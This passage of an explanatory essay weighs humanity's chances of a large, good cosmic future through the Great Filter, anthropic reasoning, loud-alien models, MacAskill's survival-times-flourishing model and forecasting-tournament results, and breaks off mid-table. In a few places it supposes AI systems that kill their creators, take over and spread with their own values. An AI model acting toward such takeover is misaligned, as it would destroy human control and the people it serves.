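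Hanson illustrates the idea with five locks that a burglar has one hour to pick by trial and error. On average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar nearly always fails. When the burglar does succeed, the three hardest locks take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes, with about 14 minutes to spare. Hard steps therefore look evenly spaced in hindsight, whatever their difficulty. The great breakthroughs in the fossil record are roughly evenly spaced, which fits Carter's idea, but we can't tell from the spacing how unlikely each one was.

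*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that there may have been no hard steps. It considers five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

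A step in evolution may look unique only because the evidence of other attempts has disappeared. The ancestors of plants became able to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if it had evolved in the distant past and died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed it. Similarly, life could have begun ten times or more, with only one line surviving.

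The other explanation is that the first life prevented life from starting again. It may have eaten or outcompeted any new life that appeared. Later, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival without appealing to luck. People can't live permanently where oxygen is below about 53 to 59 per cent of its present level, and the atmosphere has stayed above that threshold for only about 400 million years. Earth has therefore been suitable for humans for roughly the last 9 per cent of its history. On this view, we arrived late because the planet had to change first, and we then evolved fairly quickly.

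If they are right, p is larger than Carter thought, and the filter is more likely to lie ahead. In the earlier example, a forecaster who raised their credence in an easy past from 50 to 80 per cent would lower their chance of a bright future from 54 to 32 per cent. Mills and colleagues explain that, on the filter argument, finding traces of ancient life on Mars would have a similar effect, because it would remove many of the early candidates for a hard step. Finding that other worlds in the Solar System had always been sterile would be more encouraging.

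There are two reasons not to move that far. First, Mills and colleagues say they have only proposed a testable alternative to the hard steps, not disproved them. Showing that an event could have been likely doesn't show that it was. Second, they accept that Earth may be an unusual planet. Oxygen might never build up on other planets, or might build up too late. A shortage of suitable planets would be a filter behind us, just as an improbable step in evolution would be.

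They describe the Great Filter as depending on the hard-steps model, but anything that makes p tiny will satisfy the inequality, with or without that model. If their argument succeeds, it removes one of the most popular reasons for thinking that p is tiny. They also report that most scientists who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because the searches have covered so little of the sky. This is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals, but a weaker one for the absence of settlers.

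### What kind of failure would leave the sky empty?

To explain the empty sky, a filter ahead of us has to stop a civilisation's successors as well as the civilisation itself. Hostile AI is therefore a poor explanation if the AI goes on to spread. If machines destroyed 90 per cent of ten million civilisations and then settled the surrounding stars, the sky would contain nine million machine civilisations. Hanson makes a similar point about predatory probes that aliens might send to destroy other life. It is hard to see why such probes wouldn't also colonise the systems they visited, since that would let them make more probes and leave less for their rivals.

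The empty sky isn't reassuring about AI either. If we are alone, no other civilisation has ever built an AI, so the silence is no evidence about how such attempts usually end. Machines travelling at almost the speed of light might also be hard to see in time, because they would arrive soon after the light that revealed them. There would be few places from which anyone could see them approaching.

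An empty sky is consistent with an AI that killed everyone and then shut down, or with wars, diseases or collapses that left no successor able to travel through space. Hanson suggests that, if our prospects look bleak, we should take nuclear war and ecological collapse more seriously, be especially careful with physics experiments that might destroy the world, and build refuges where some people could survive a disaster.

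But few of these dangers seem reliable enough to stop millions of civilisations with different biology and politics. A physical barrier to interstellar travel would be more reliable, because it would stop every civilisation regardless of what it chose. If that is the filter, civilisations like ours might usually survive for a long time but never leave their own star systems.

Civilisations may also spread without becoming visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that autonomous machines could expand while leaving only weak traces. The absence of civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies would then show that easily visible expansion is rare, but wouldn't rule out quiet expansion. The paper recommends searching for faint signs of technology and for alien objects near Earth. One existing proposal is to look for such objects in detailed images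 of the Moon.

A civilisation might have good reasons to be quiet. Rebuilding every star system could slow its expansion. Visible changes could also make others see it as hostile or help them plan an attack. If most settlers think this way, q could be tiny even if many civilisations reach a large cosmic future.

Here again, the explanation fails if even a small fraction of civilisations are exceptions. If ten million civilisations spread and 99.99 per cent of them are quiet, a thousand loud ones remain. Hanson expects competition to favour groups that use more of the resources around them, and thinks that guarding large areas against such groups would take a lot of resources. He accepts that we could miss small colonies in the asteroid belt, but we would know if someone had rebuilt most of it.

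### Does our existence put the filter ahead of us?

In their calculations, Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from our existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that SIA therefore implies that much of the filter is ahead of us.

The forecaster from the earlier example can follow the argument in three steps:

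- Planets reach our stage a billion times more often if the past was easy, so SIA multiplies the weight of an easy past by a billion.
- The empty sky rules out an easy past combined with a bright future.
- Nearly all the remaining weight lies on an easy past combined with a bleak future.

If the forecaster starts with a 50 per cent credence in an easy past, the chance of a bright future falls from 54 per cent to about 2 in a billion. To end at even odds, the forecaster would have to start with only about a one-in-a-billion chance of a bleak future.

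*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* raises the question of why SIA counters the ordinary doomsday argument but not the filter version. The ordinary argument compares histories with equally many people at our stage, so SIA only cancels the effect of our early birth rank. The filter version compares universes with different numbers of civilisations at our stage. A late filter allows many more of them than an early one, and nothing cancels that difference.

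The simplest way to avoid this problem is to reject SIA, as some people do because it favours crowded universes, but that may not remove the problem entirely. According to *Katja Grace*, a short biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, her work *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter* finds that SIA, the self-sampling assumption and a third principle all imply that the future part of the filter is larger than we would otherwise think.

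*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument, like every argument about the filter, depends on dates such as the age of the galaxy, which we know roughly. If civilisations at our stage had only just begun to appear, none would have had time to reach us, so the sky would look empty even if civilisations reached our stage easily and had bright futures ahead. How much this weakens Grace's argument depends on how plausible that timing is. But most Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are older than Earth, so if reaching our stage were easy, many civilisations should have had a long head start.

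*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* discusses Grace's argument and a similar one that Ord and a co-author published in 2020. It accepts that, if there are no simulations, SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject a very large early filter. But if civilisations that settle galaxies simulate enough people in our situation, SIA changes the conclusion from "we will almost certainly fail" to "we are almost certainly simulated". That conclusion does little to support humanity's prospects as most people understand them.

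If nearly every civilisation fails, many of them must have noticed the empty sky and taken precautions. In that case, if we think of a precaution, that is some evidence that others thought of it too and it didn't save them. The only exceptions are precautions that are unusual or that depend on some peculiarity of humans.

### Loud civilisations

Some researchers think the sky looks empty because we are early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly alter the regions they control, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. The paper starts from the puzzle of why we are here only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, and if evolution must pass n hard steps, the chance of success in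 a given time grows as that time to the power of n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear far in the future, around small stars.

Their answer is that loud civilisations set a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before then. The model has three inputs:

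- **The number of hard steps.** Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion years, and life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. In Carter's model the first figure suggests about four hard steps and the second about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **The rate at which loud civilisations appear.** They assume that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin.
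- **The speed of expansion.** Slow loud civilisations would cover large parts of our sky. Because we see none, they must expand at more than half the speed of light, so that most of them would arrive before anyone had long to look at them.

With these inputs, there is only about one loud civilisation per million galaxies, yet loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another loud civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years.

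The model doesn't estimate humanity's chance of becoming loud. It links that chance to how many quiet civilisations there are. If there are R quiet civilisations for every loud one, and we are a typical quiet one, then:

chance that we become loud = 1 / R

The number of loud civilisations is already fixed by the other inputs, so a sky with many quiet neighbours requires a high R and leaves us with a low chance:

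| To expect at least one other quiet civilisation | R must be more than | Our chance of becoming loud is less than |
|---|---|---|
| Active somewhere and sometime that we could now see | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At any time in the history of our galaxy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume six hard steps, expansion at close to the speed of light and quiet civilisations that last a million years. Shorter lifetimes would require an even higher R for the first and last rows. We should therefore not expect both to hear from neighbours in our galaxy soon and to spread through space ourselves.

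The table implies that humanity's chance is below 1 in 10,000 only if there has been another civilisation in our galaxy. Hanson made this point in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, in reply to the astrophysicist Avi Loeb, who had concluded from the table that our chance is that low. If there has been no other civilisation in our galaxy, 10,000 is an upper limit on R instead of a lower one, and our chance could be high.

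The chance of a large cosmic future could also be higher than 1/R, because the formula covers only civilisations that become loud within about ten million years and leaves out those that spread quietly or much later. But someone who accepts SIA should lower the estimate, because SIA weights each value of R in proportion to its size. This is a milder form of Grace's argument. If R is equally likely to be 10 or 10,000, our average chance of becoming loud is about 5 per cent. Under SIA, the larger value becomes a thousand times more likely than the smaller one, and the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

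### Two polls with very different answers

Hanson tested people's intuitions about R with two Twitter polls in March 2021, reported in *SETI Optimism is Human Future Pessimism*. One asked for the ratio of quiet to loud civilisations in the universe. The median answer was about 2,500, which would give a typical quiet civilisation a 0.04 per cent chance of producing a loud one. The other asked for the chance that our own civilisation would produce a loud one within ten million years. The median answer was about 40 per cent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5.

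The two medians differ by a factor of a thousand, although both polls gave the same definitions and described humanity as a quiet civilisation. The time limit can't explain the gap, because only the second poll had one and it should have lowered the answer. People may be more hopeful about their own descendants than about aliens.

But a person could consistently give both answers. Suppose you think there is a 40 per cent chance that nearly all civilisations become loud and a 60 per cent chance that only one in 2,500 does. Your best guess for the ratio is 2,500, because that is the more likely case, but your chance that humanity becomes loud is still about 40 per cent. The polls do show that asking what usually happens to civilisations can produce a very different number from asking what will happen to ours.

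### How strong is the case for loud civilisations?

The argument from our early date resembles the doomsday argument, and Dieks's objection applies to it too. To find the date surprising, we have to imagine someone who knows how long stars last and how life evolves but doesn't know when they live. It is unclear how likely loud civilisations should seem to such a person. If they start with odds of a million to one against loud civilisations, an early date that favours them by a thousand to one still leaves the odds at a thousand to one against.

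Similar reasoning can count against the model. If loud civilisations fill the universe, most observers will live inside one, long after our time, so it is surprising that we live early and outside all of them. Hanson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing us only with civilisations that arise in empty space, but that choice of reference class needs to be justified, as it does in the doomsday argument.

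The model also requires that some civilisations expand at close to the highest possible speed, survive until they meet others, visibly change the regions they control, and keep new civilisations from arising there. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. Defenders can answer that a few exceptions are enough, since one civilisation that meets all the conditions could take over a million galaxies. This answer holds only if meeting them all is possible, however difficult.

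If loud civilisations altered their regions only subtly, much of the model would still hold. Astronomers could no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, but they might find long circular borders between altered and unaltered regions, which Hanson and colleagues suggest searching for.

The astronomer David Kipping made three criticisms in a video, which Hanson quotes in his reply. Kipping says we don't know whether the hard-steps model is true. He thinks the simplest explanation for our early date is that the small, long-lived stars called red dwarfs can't support creatures like us. And he objects that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens who move too fast for us to see.

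His point about red dwarfs is the strongest. If no planet stays habitable for longer than about 10 billion years, Hanson and colleagues' own calculations place us in the earliest 11 per cent of civilisations, assuming six hard steps. That is a mild coincidence, and we hardly need aliens who fill the universe to explain it. Hanson replies that ocean worlds, which are common, may avoid most of the problems that planets around small stars face. Astronomers may eventually settle this by studying such planets. The work of Mills and colleagues strengthens Kipping's first criticism, because without hard steps the model loses one of its three inputs.

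On the third criticism, Hanson answers that the high speed is inferred from the data, and that we will learn how fast ships can travel as our engineering improves. Loeb also objects that travelling near the speed of light would need an unrealistic amount of energy and shielding. Hanson thinks aliens with millions of years more progress might manage it, which is possible but hard to check.

Kipping's own explanation is much worse news for humanity than the model he rejects. He suggests that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like Earth, given a few billion years, but that civilisations hardly ever begin to expand. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars. If only one in a million has a planet where intelligence arises, there are 10¹⁸ civilisations, and each must have an extraordinarily small chance of becoming visible from afar. Hanson finds this very hard to believe, given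 the engineering case for settlement and the competitive pressure to expand. He finds it easier to believe that planets like Earth are extremely rare, or that life usually gets stuck in a bad form soon after it begins.

A commenter on Hanson's reply argued that Kipping's tiny probability need not mean disaster. Civilisations might prefer to stay close together, because messages between stars take years, or might gather around giant black holes for their energy. Life in such places could be long and good, but a civilisation that never spread beyond a single star system would still have missed the large cosmic future.

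### How much space would be left for us?

Even if humanity spreads, others may have taken much of the universe first. Under SIA, this is close to certain if settlement is possible. SIA gives more weight to universes with more civilisations, but the empty sky rules out there being so many that one would already have reached us. The most likely density of civilisations is therefore just below that limit.

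A simulation based on this reasoning assumed that ships travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. By the time ships from Earth arrived, other civilisations had settled, on average, about 95 per cent of the space those ships could reach. Other civilisations would eventually have settled roughly two-thirds of the remaining 5 per cent if humanity had stayed at home. At the median density of civilisations, humanity's share was 0.5 per cent. The average was higher because it included some much emptier universes.

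The simulation left out scenarios in which almost nobody can settle space, so its results don't count against Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead. They show what humanity could expect after getting past any such filter. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, ships launched at that speed could reach 762 million galaxies. Five per cent of that is about 38 million, and half a per cent is nearly four million. Rivals on that scale would leave humanity with a future much smaller than Newberry's largest totals, but still a large cosmic one.

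## Could humanity's descendants fill the sky and still fail?

A civilisation could spread across millions of galaxies and do very little good with them. One way this could happen is Bostrom's "flawed realisation", in which a mature civilisation takes a permanently bad form. A future could also fall far short of what was possible even if everyone in it was content. To estimate the chance of a future that is both large and good, we therefore also need to forecast what people or their successors would do with the space they settled.

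### Surviving times flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, models the value of the future as a product:

expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and extinction is worth zero. A future worth 10 per cent is therefore as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

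MacAskill illustrates the model with 80 per cent for Surviving and 10 per cent for Flourishing, so the expected value is 8 per cent of that of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points.

These figures are illustrative, though he calls them "close to my views". Commenting online as wdmacaskill, he put the risk "a little lower" than 20 per cent, but not ten times lower, and Flourishing at 10 per cent or less. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that his estimate of Flourishing was below 1 per cent in an earlier book, rose to nearly 10 per cent, and is now between 5 and 10 per cent. Together, these views put the expected value of the future at roughly 4 to 10 per cent of that of the best feasible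 future.

*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026), a formal statement of the model, gives a much wider range of reasonable estimates. The table adds the gains they imply, in percentage points of the best feasible value:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (illustration) | 10% | 8% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
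| 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

Flourishing is an average across the futures in which humanity survives, so it limits the chance of success but doesn't determine it. Ten per cent could mean that every surviving future is a tenth as good as it could be, or that one in ten is perfect and the rest are worthless. If no future is worse than extinction, an average of 10 per cent allows at most one surviving future in five to be at least half as good as it could be. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, humanity has at most a 16 per cent chance of reaching that threshold. The chance of falling short is therefore at least 84 per cent, and catastrophe this century accounts for only 20 of those percentage points.

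Surviving, as MacAskill defines it, is not the same as expanding either. If AI systems with worthless goals took over and settled every galaxy in reach, he would count this as a failure to survive. He would say the same of any event that locks humanity into a future worth less than 0.1 per cent of the best one. If value is proportional to resources, that would include an event that confined a flourishing civilisation to the Milky Way, one of about 20 billion galaxies in reach.

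The model also leaves out catastrophes after this century. The full formula has a third factor, the chance of surviving for roughly another billion years, which MacAskill drops because he assumes nobody today can change it. Dropping it doesn't affect comparisons between ways to improve the future, but it does affect a forecast. If that chance is one half, the expected value in his illustration falls from 8 per cent to 4. In the online discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), he said he expects a civilisation that survives the next century to last a very long time, which amounts to accepting the time of perils hypothesis.

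Survival and flourishing may also be correlated. In another of MacAskill's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and Flourishing at 1 per cent. The average risk is still 20 per cent and the average Flourishing 10 per cent. But well-run worlds survive more often, so a surviving world has an expected Flourishing of 12 per cent. A world that would have ended without someone's intervention is 95 per cent likely to be badly run, so its expected Flourishing is only 1.9 per cent.

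One commenter on the announcement thought the relationship might be the opposite, with a single all-powerful government making survival more likely and a flourishing future less likely. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also produced much of human progress.

### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that few of the futures humanity might drift into would achieve most of what is possible. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Cooperation has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call this a success, but it could still lose most of its potential value in ways that its inhabitants might never notice:

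- **Size.** If extra happy lives make the world better, a galaxy of them could be worth billions of times more than a single solar system.
- **Digital minds.** If people own them like any other software, most of the minds in existence might be far worse off than they could be. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
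- **Well-being.** Beings designed to feel only bliss would be ideal if experience is all that matters. They would be nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and freedom.
- **Territory.** If whoever reaches a star first can keep it, a handful of people might own nearly everything. Sharing the stars equally could give most of them to people who would waste them.

Some of these mistakes are opposites, so there may be no choice that is safe on every moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that large moral errors are normal. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. People with different moral outlooks today also think the world is badly flawed, but they disagree about why. A cosmopolitan points to children dying of preventable diseases,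 an opponent of abortion to the more than 70 million abortions a year.

Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of independent factors to show how one flaw can ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, and its median is below 0.01. The top 0.1 per cent of futures have a value of at least about 0.48, and only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach half that value.

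But the factors may not be independent. If something like good government gave all five the same value, the average product would rise to 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the best one in a thousand. In the discussion of his announcement, MacAskill concluded that if value is a product, it is better for the factors to succeed or fail together, as they would under a single decision-maker. This is an argument for central control, at least beyond our solar system, and he said he felt "really torn" about it.

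### When value levels off

How narrow the target is depends largely on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice as many stars put to the same use are worth twice as much, so even a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy are probably far more valuable than others.

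Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, as evidence for such differences, a preliminary survey in which people compared their two most intense experiences. More than half rated the most intense as at least twice as intense as the other. But intensity isn't the same as value, and a factor of two is small compared with the differences the argument depends on.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will reject this, and some may conclude that value levels off as the future grows. If it levels off early enough, a modest good future is already close to the best, and filling the sky adds little. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 80 per cent of the best feasible future on this kind of view and 0.01 per cent on a linear one.

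They reply that most versions of this idea still make the target narrow:

| What levels off | How good and bad things combine | Is a modest good future close to the best? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the whole universe | In any way | No. The universe is so large that humanity's contribution is tiny, and over a small range the curve is almost a straight line. |
| The value that humanity adds | Each levels off separately | Only if almost nothing bad happens. One star system's worth of bad things could outweigh half the value of a universe of good ones. |
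| The value that humanity adds | They cancel out first, and the net total levels off | Yes |

Only the last version makes success easy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has serious problems. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of misery, adding a single happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best possible. And if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, this view might imply that extinction is better than even a small risk of something terrible.

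These are good reasons to doubt the easy version, but the linear view implies that we should prefer a 0.001 per cent chance, which is at least as hard to accept. Success is easy in only one row of the table, but that doesn't show that easy success is unlikely, because a reader could give that row more credence than the other two combined.

### Would people find the target anyway?

Humanity might hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. Forethought considers whether people might similarly come to agree on what makes a future good and then bring one about.

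There are some hopeful signs. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom. Attitudes to slavery and to women have improved over the past few centuries, and advanced AI could help people think about ethics for longer and with fewer mistakes. People may also become so rich that they run out of things to buy for themselves and spend most of their money making the world better.

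Forethought finds each of these signs weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree about them now could disagree once everyone has plenty of both and has to decide how to use them. Past moral progress often came from victims who organised and protested. Farm animals can't do this, and digital minds might be designed never to. Great wealth hasn't made people very generous so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

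The essay's main argument against expecting agreement applies whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, careful thinkers might discover them but find them so strange that they refuse to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. This is a strong argument against everyone agreeing on exactly how to use each galaxy, but a weaker one against rough agreement that lives should be happy and free. Rough agreement would be enough if value levels off early, so much of the pessimism about agreement depends on only a narrow range of futures being good enough.

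Trade may be more promising, because it doesn't require people to agree about values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything, and that people whose priority is reducing suffering could benefit too.

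Such bargains are harder when several groups have linear preferences and want to use the same galaxies in different ways. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences would have them. If everyone with linear preferences controlled an equal share of the galaxies and could not trade, about 1 per cent of the galaxies would then go to the best use. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority bans what a minority values most.

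Threats could do even more damage. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless another group hands over its resources. If bad things matter much more than good ones, even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value if they were carried out.

In a 2026 online debate about the series, one reader argued that, since Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think humanity will probably miss the best futures, people should concentrate on steadily improving society. Moorhouse hoped that improving society and aiming for the best futures would favour similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He added that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be empty or joyless. It could still be far better than anything people have experienced.

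### Futures worse than nothing

MacAskill's model assumes that Flourishing is positive, so that surviving is better than extinction on average. Some people doubt this. One commenter on his announcement pointed out that most wild animals may have bad lives, and that people might create vast numbers of digital minds for their own use without knowing whether those minds suffer.

MacAskill doesn't think wild animals would matter much. So little of the Sun's energy reaches Earth that he expects digital beings in our solar system alone to outnumber them by more than a billion to one. The value of the future would then depend almost entirely on how those digital beings felt, which makes the second worry more important.

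A large future could be bad overall even if most of it went well. MacAskill's personal estimate, from unpublished work, is that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. If each unit of resources produced the same amount of either happiness or suffering, the future would be worse than nothing once more than 20 per cent of resources produced suffering at a weight of 4, or more than 9 per cent at a weight of 10. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, so he focuses mainly on missed chances, though he is "far from certain" about this.

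Expansion could also do harm by displacing aliens. MacAskill guesses there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If those aliens would have used it well, and machines from Earth instead filled it with worthless structures, the universe would be worse off than if Earth had stayed lifeless.

If the average surviving future is bad, reducing the risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future. With Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at minus 10 per cent, the expected value is minus 8 per cent, and certain survival would lower it to minus 10 per cent. A person who accepts those numbers could think it better that humanity never leaves Earth.

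If some futures have negative value, a low average also no longer implies a low chance of success. If surviving futures have a 55 per cent chance of being the best feasible and a 45 per cent chance of being as bad as the best is good, Flourishing is still 10 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, humanity would have a 44 per cent chance of the best future, far above the earlier limit of 16 per cent on the chance of a future even half as good.

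### One forecast, several chances of failure

People who agree completely about what will happen can therefore disagree about how likely humanity is to fail. Suppose they all accept this invented forecast:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| A. A catastrophe leaves nothing that could ever spread | 20% |
| B. A happy civilisation stays in the Solar System | 30% |
| C. AI systems with their own values replace humanity and spread | 10% |
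| D. People spread widely and live ordinary happy lives | 30% |
| E. People spread widely and use nearly everything in the best way | 10% |

Their chances of failure depend on which outcomes they count as success:

| What the person wants | Successes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any civilisation from Earth to spread | C, D, E | 50% |
| Good human lives, with value that levels off early | B, D, E | 30% |
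| The same, but with AI systems as welcome heirs | B, C, D, E | 20% |
| The best use of nearly all resources | E | 90% |
| Good lives at home, with the rest of space left alone | B | 70% |

Few forecasters say which of these standards they use. People already disagree about outcome C. In the 2026 discussion, Moorhouse observed that some want the future to stay recognisably human, while others think a great future would have to be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge.

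People who are unsure which standard is right can weight each estimate by how likely they think its standard is to be right. Someone torn evenly between the 30 per cent and 90 per cent rows would put the chance of failure at 60 per cent. Combining the values themselves is harder, because there is no agreed way to compare the stakes on a linear view with those on a view that levels off. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods give the linear view more influence.

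Ord and MacAskill may disagree in this way. They roughly agree about the risk of catastrophe over the next century, but Ord gives humanity an even chance of a future close to the best possible. If "close" means at least 90 per cent as good, and no future is worse than extinction, his estimate implies an expected value of at least 45 per cent of the best future's, more than four times MacAskill's figure. Ord may expect people to make better choices, or he may count a wider range of futures as close to the best.

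## Why do forecasters disagree so widely, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

Ord and MacAskill may disagree partly because they judge the future by different standards. But forecasters also give very different answers to the same question, with the same wording and deadline. The clearest example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions.

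### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly no more than two years ahead. The experts specialised in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or in existential risk generally.

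Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so the institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast. It wants to find out whether these skills help identify reliable long-range forecasters early.

The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the online discussion of it. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity.

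| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were farthest apart on AI. In relative terms, they were also far apart on nuclear war, where the experts' median estimate for extinction was about seven times the superforecasters'. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear weapons too. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about how fragile humanity is in general.

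The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. They put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01 per cent, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord rated engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, although his figures also include collapses that leave survivors.

Individuals within a group differed far more than the groups did. Among superforecasters who didn't answer zero, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest.

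Few participants in the forecasting tournament changed their minds, even among the most active. Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, explains that people had hoped for agreement because experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and prizes would give everyone a reason to be accurate.

Some participants later blamed the format. Teams argued through written comments, and a reply could take more than a week. One participant remembered their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

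Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because predicting what forecasters think is different from predicting what will happen.

### Percentages or odds?

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, close to the experts' figure. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and had them complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. Their estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

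The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. The examples included the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. People may have chosen tiny numbers in the follow-up because they had just read some, but they may equally have chosen large ones in the original survey because few people think of a percentage below 1. So the results don't show which answer is closer to what people believe, or whether most had a definite belief at all.

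An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. This is plausible, but the comparison covered only the public. Even a thousandfold drop, much smaller than the public's, would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 1 per cent to 1 in 100,000.

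### Who has been right so far?

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

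| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
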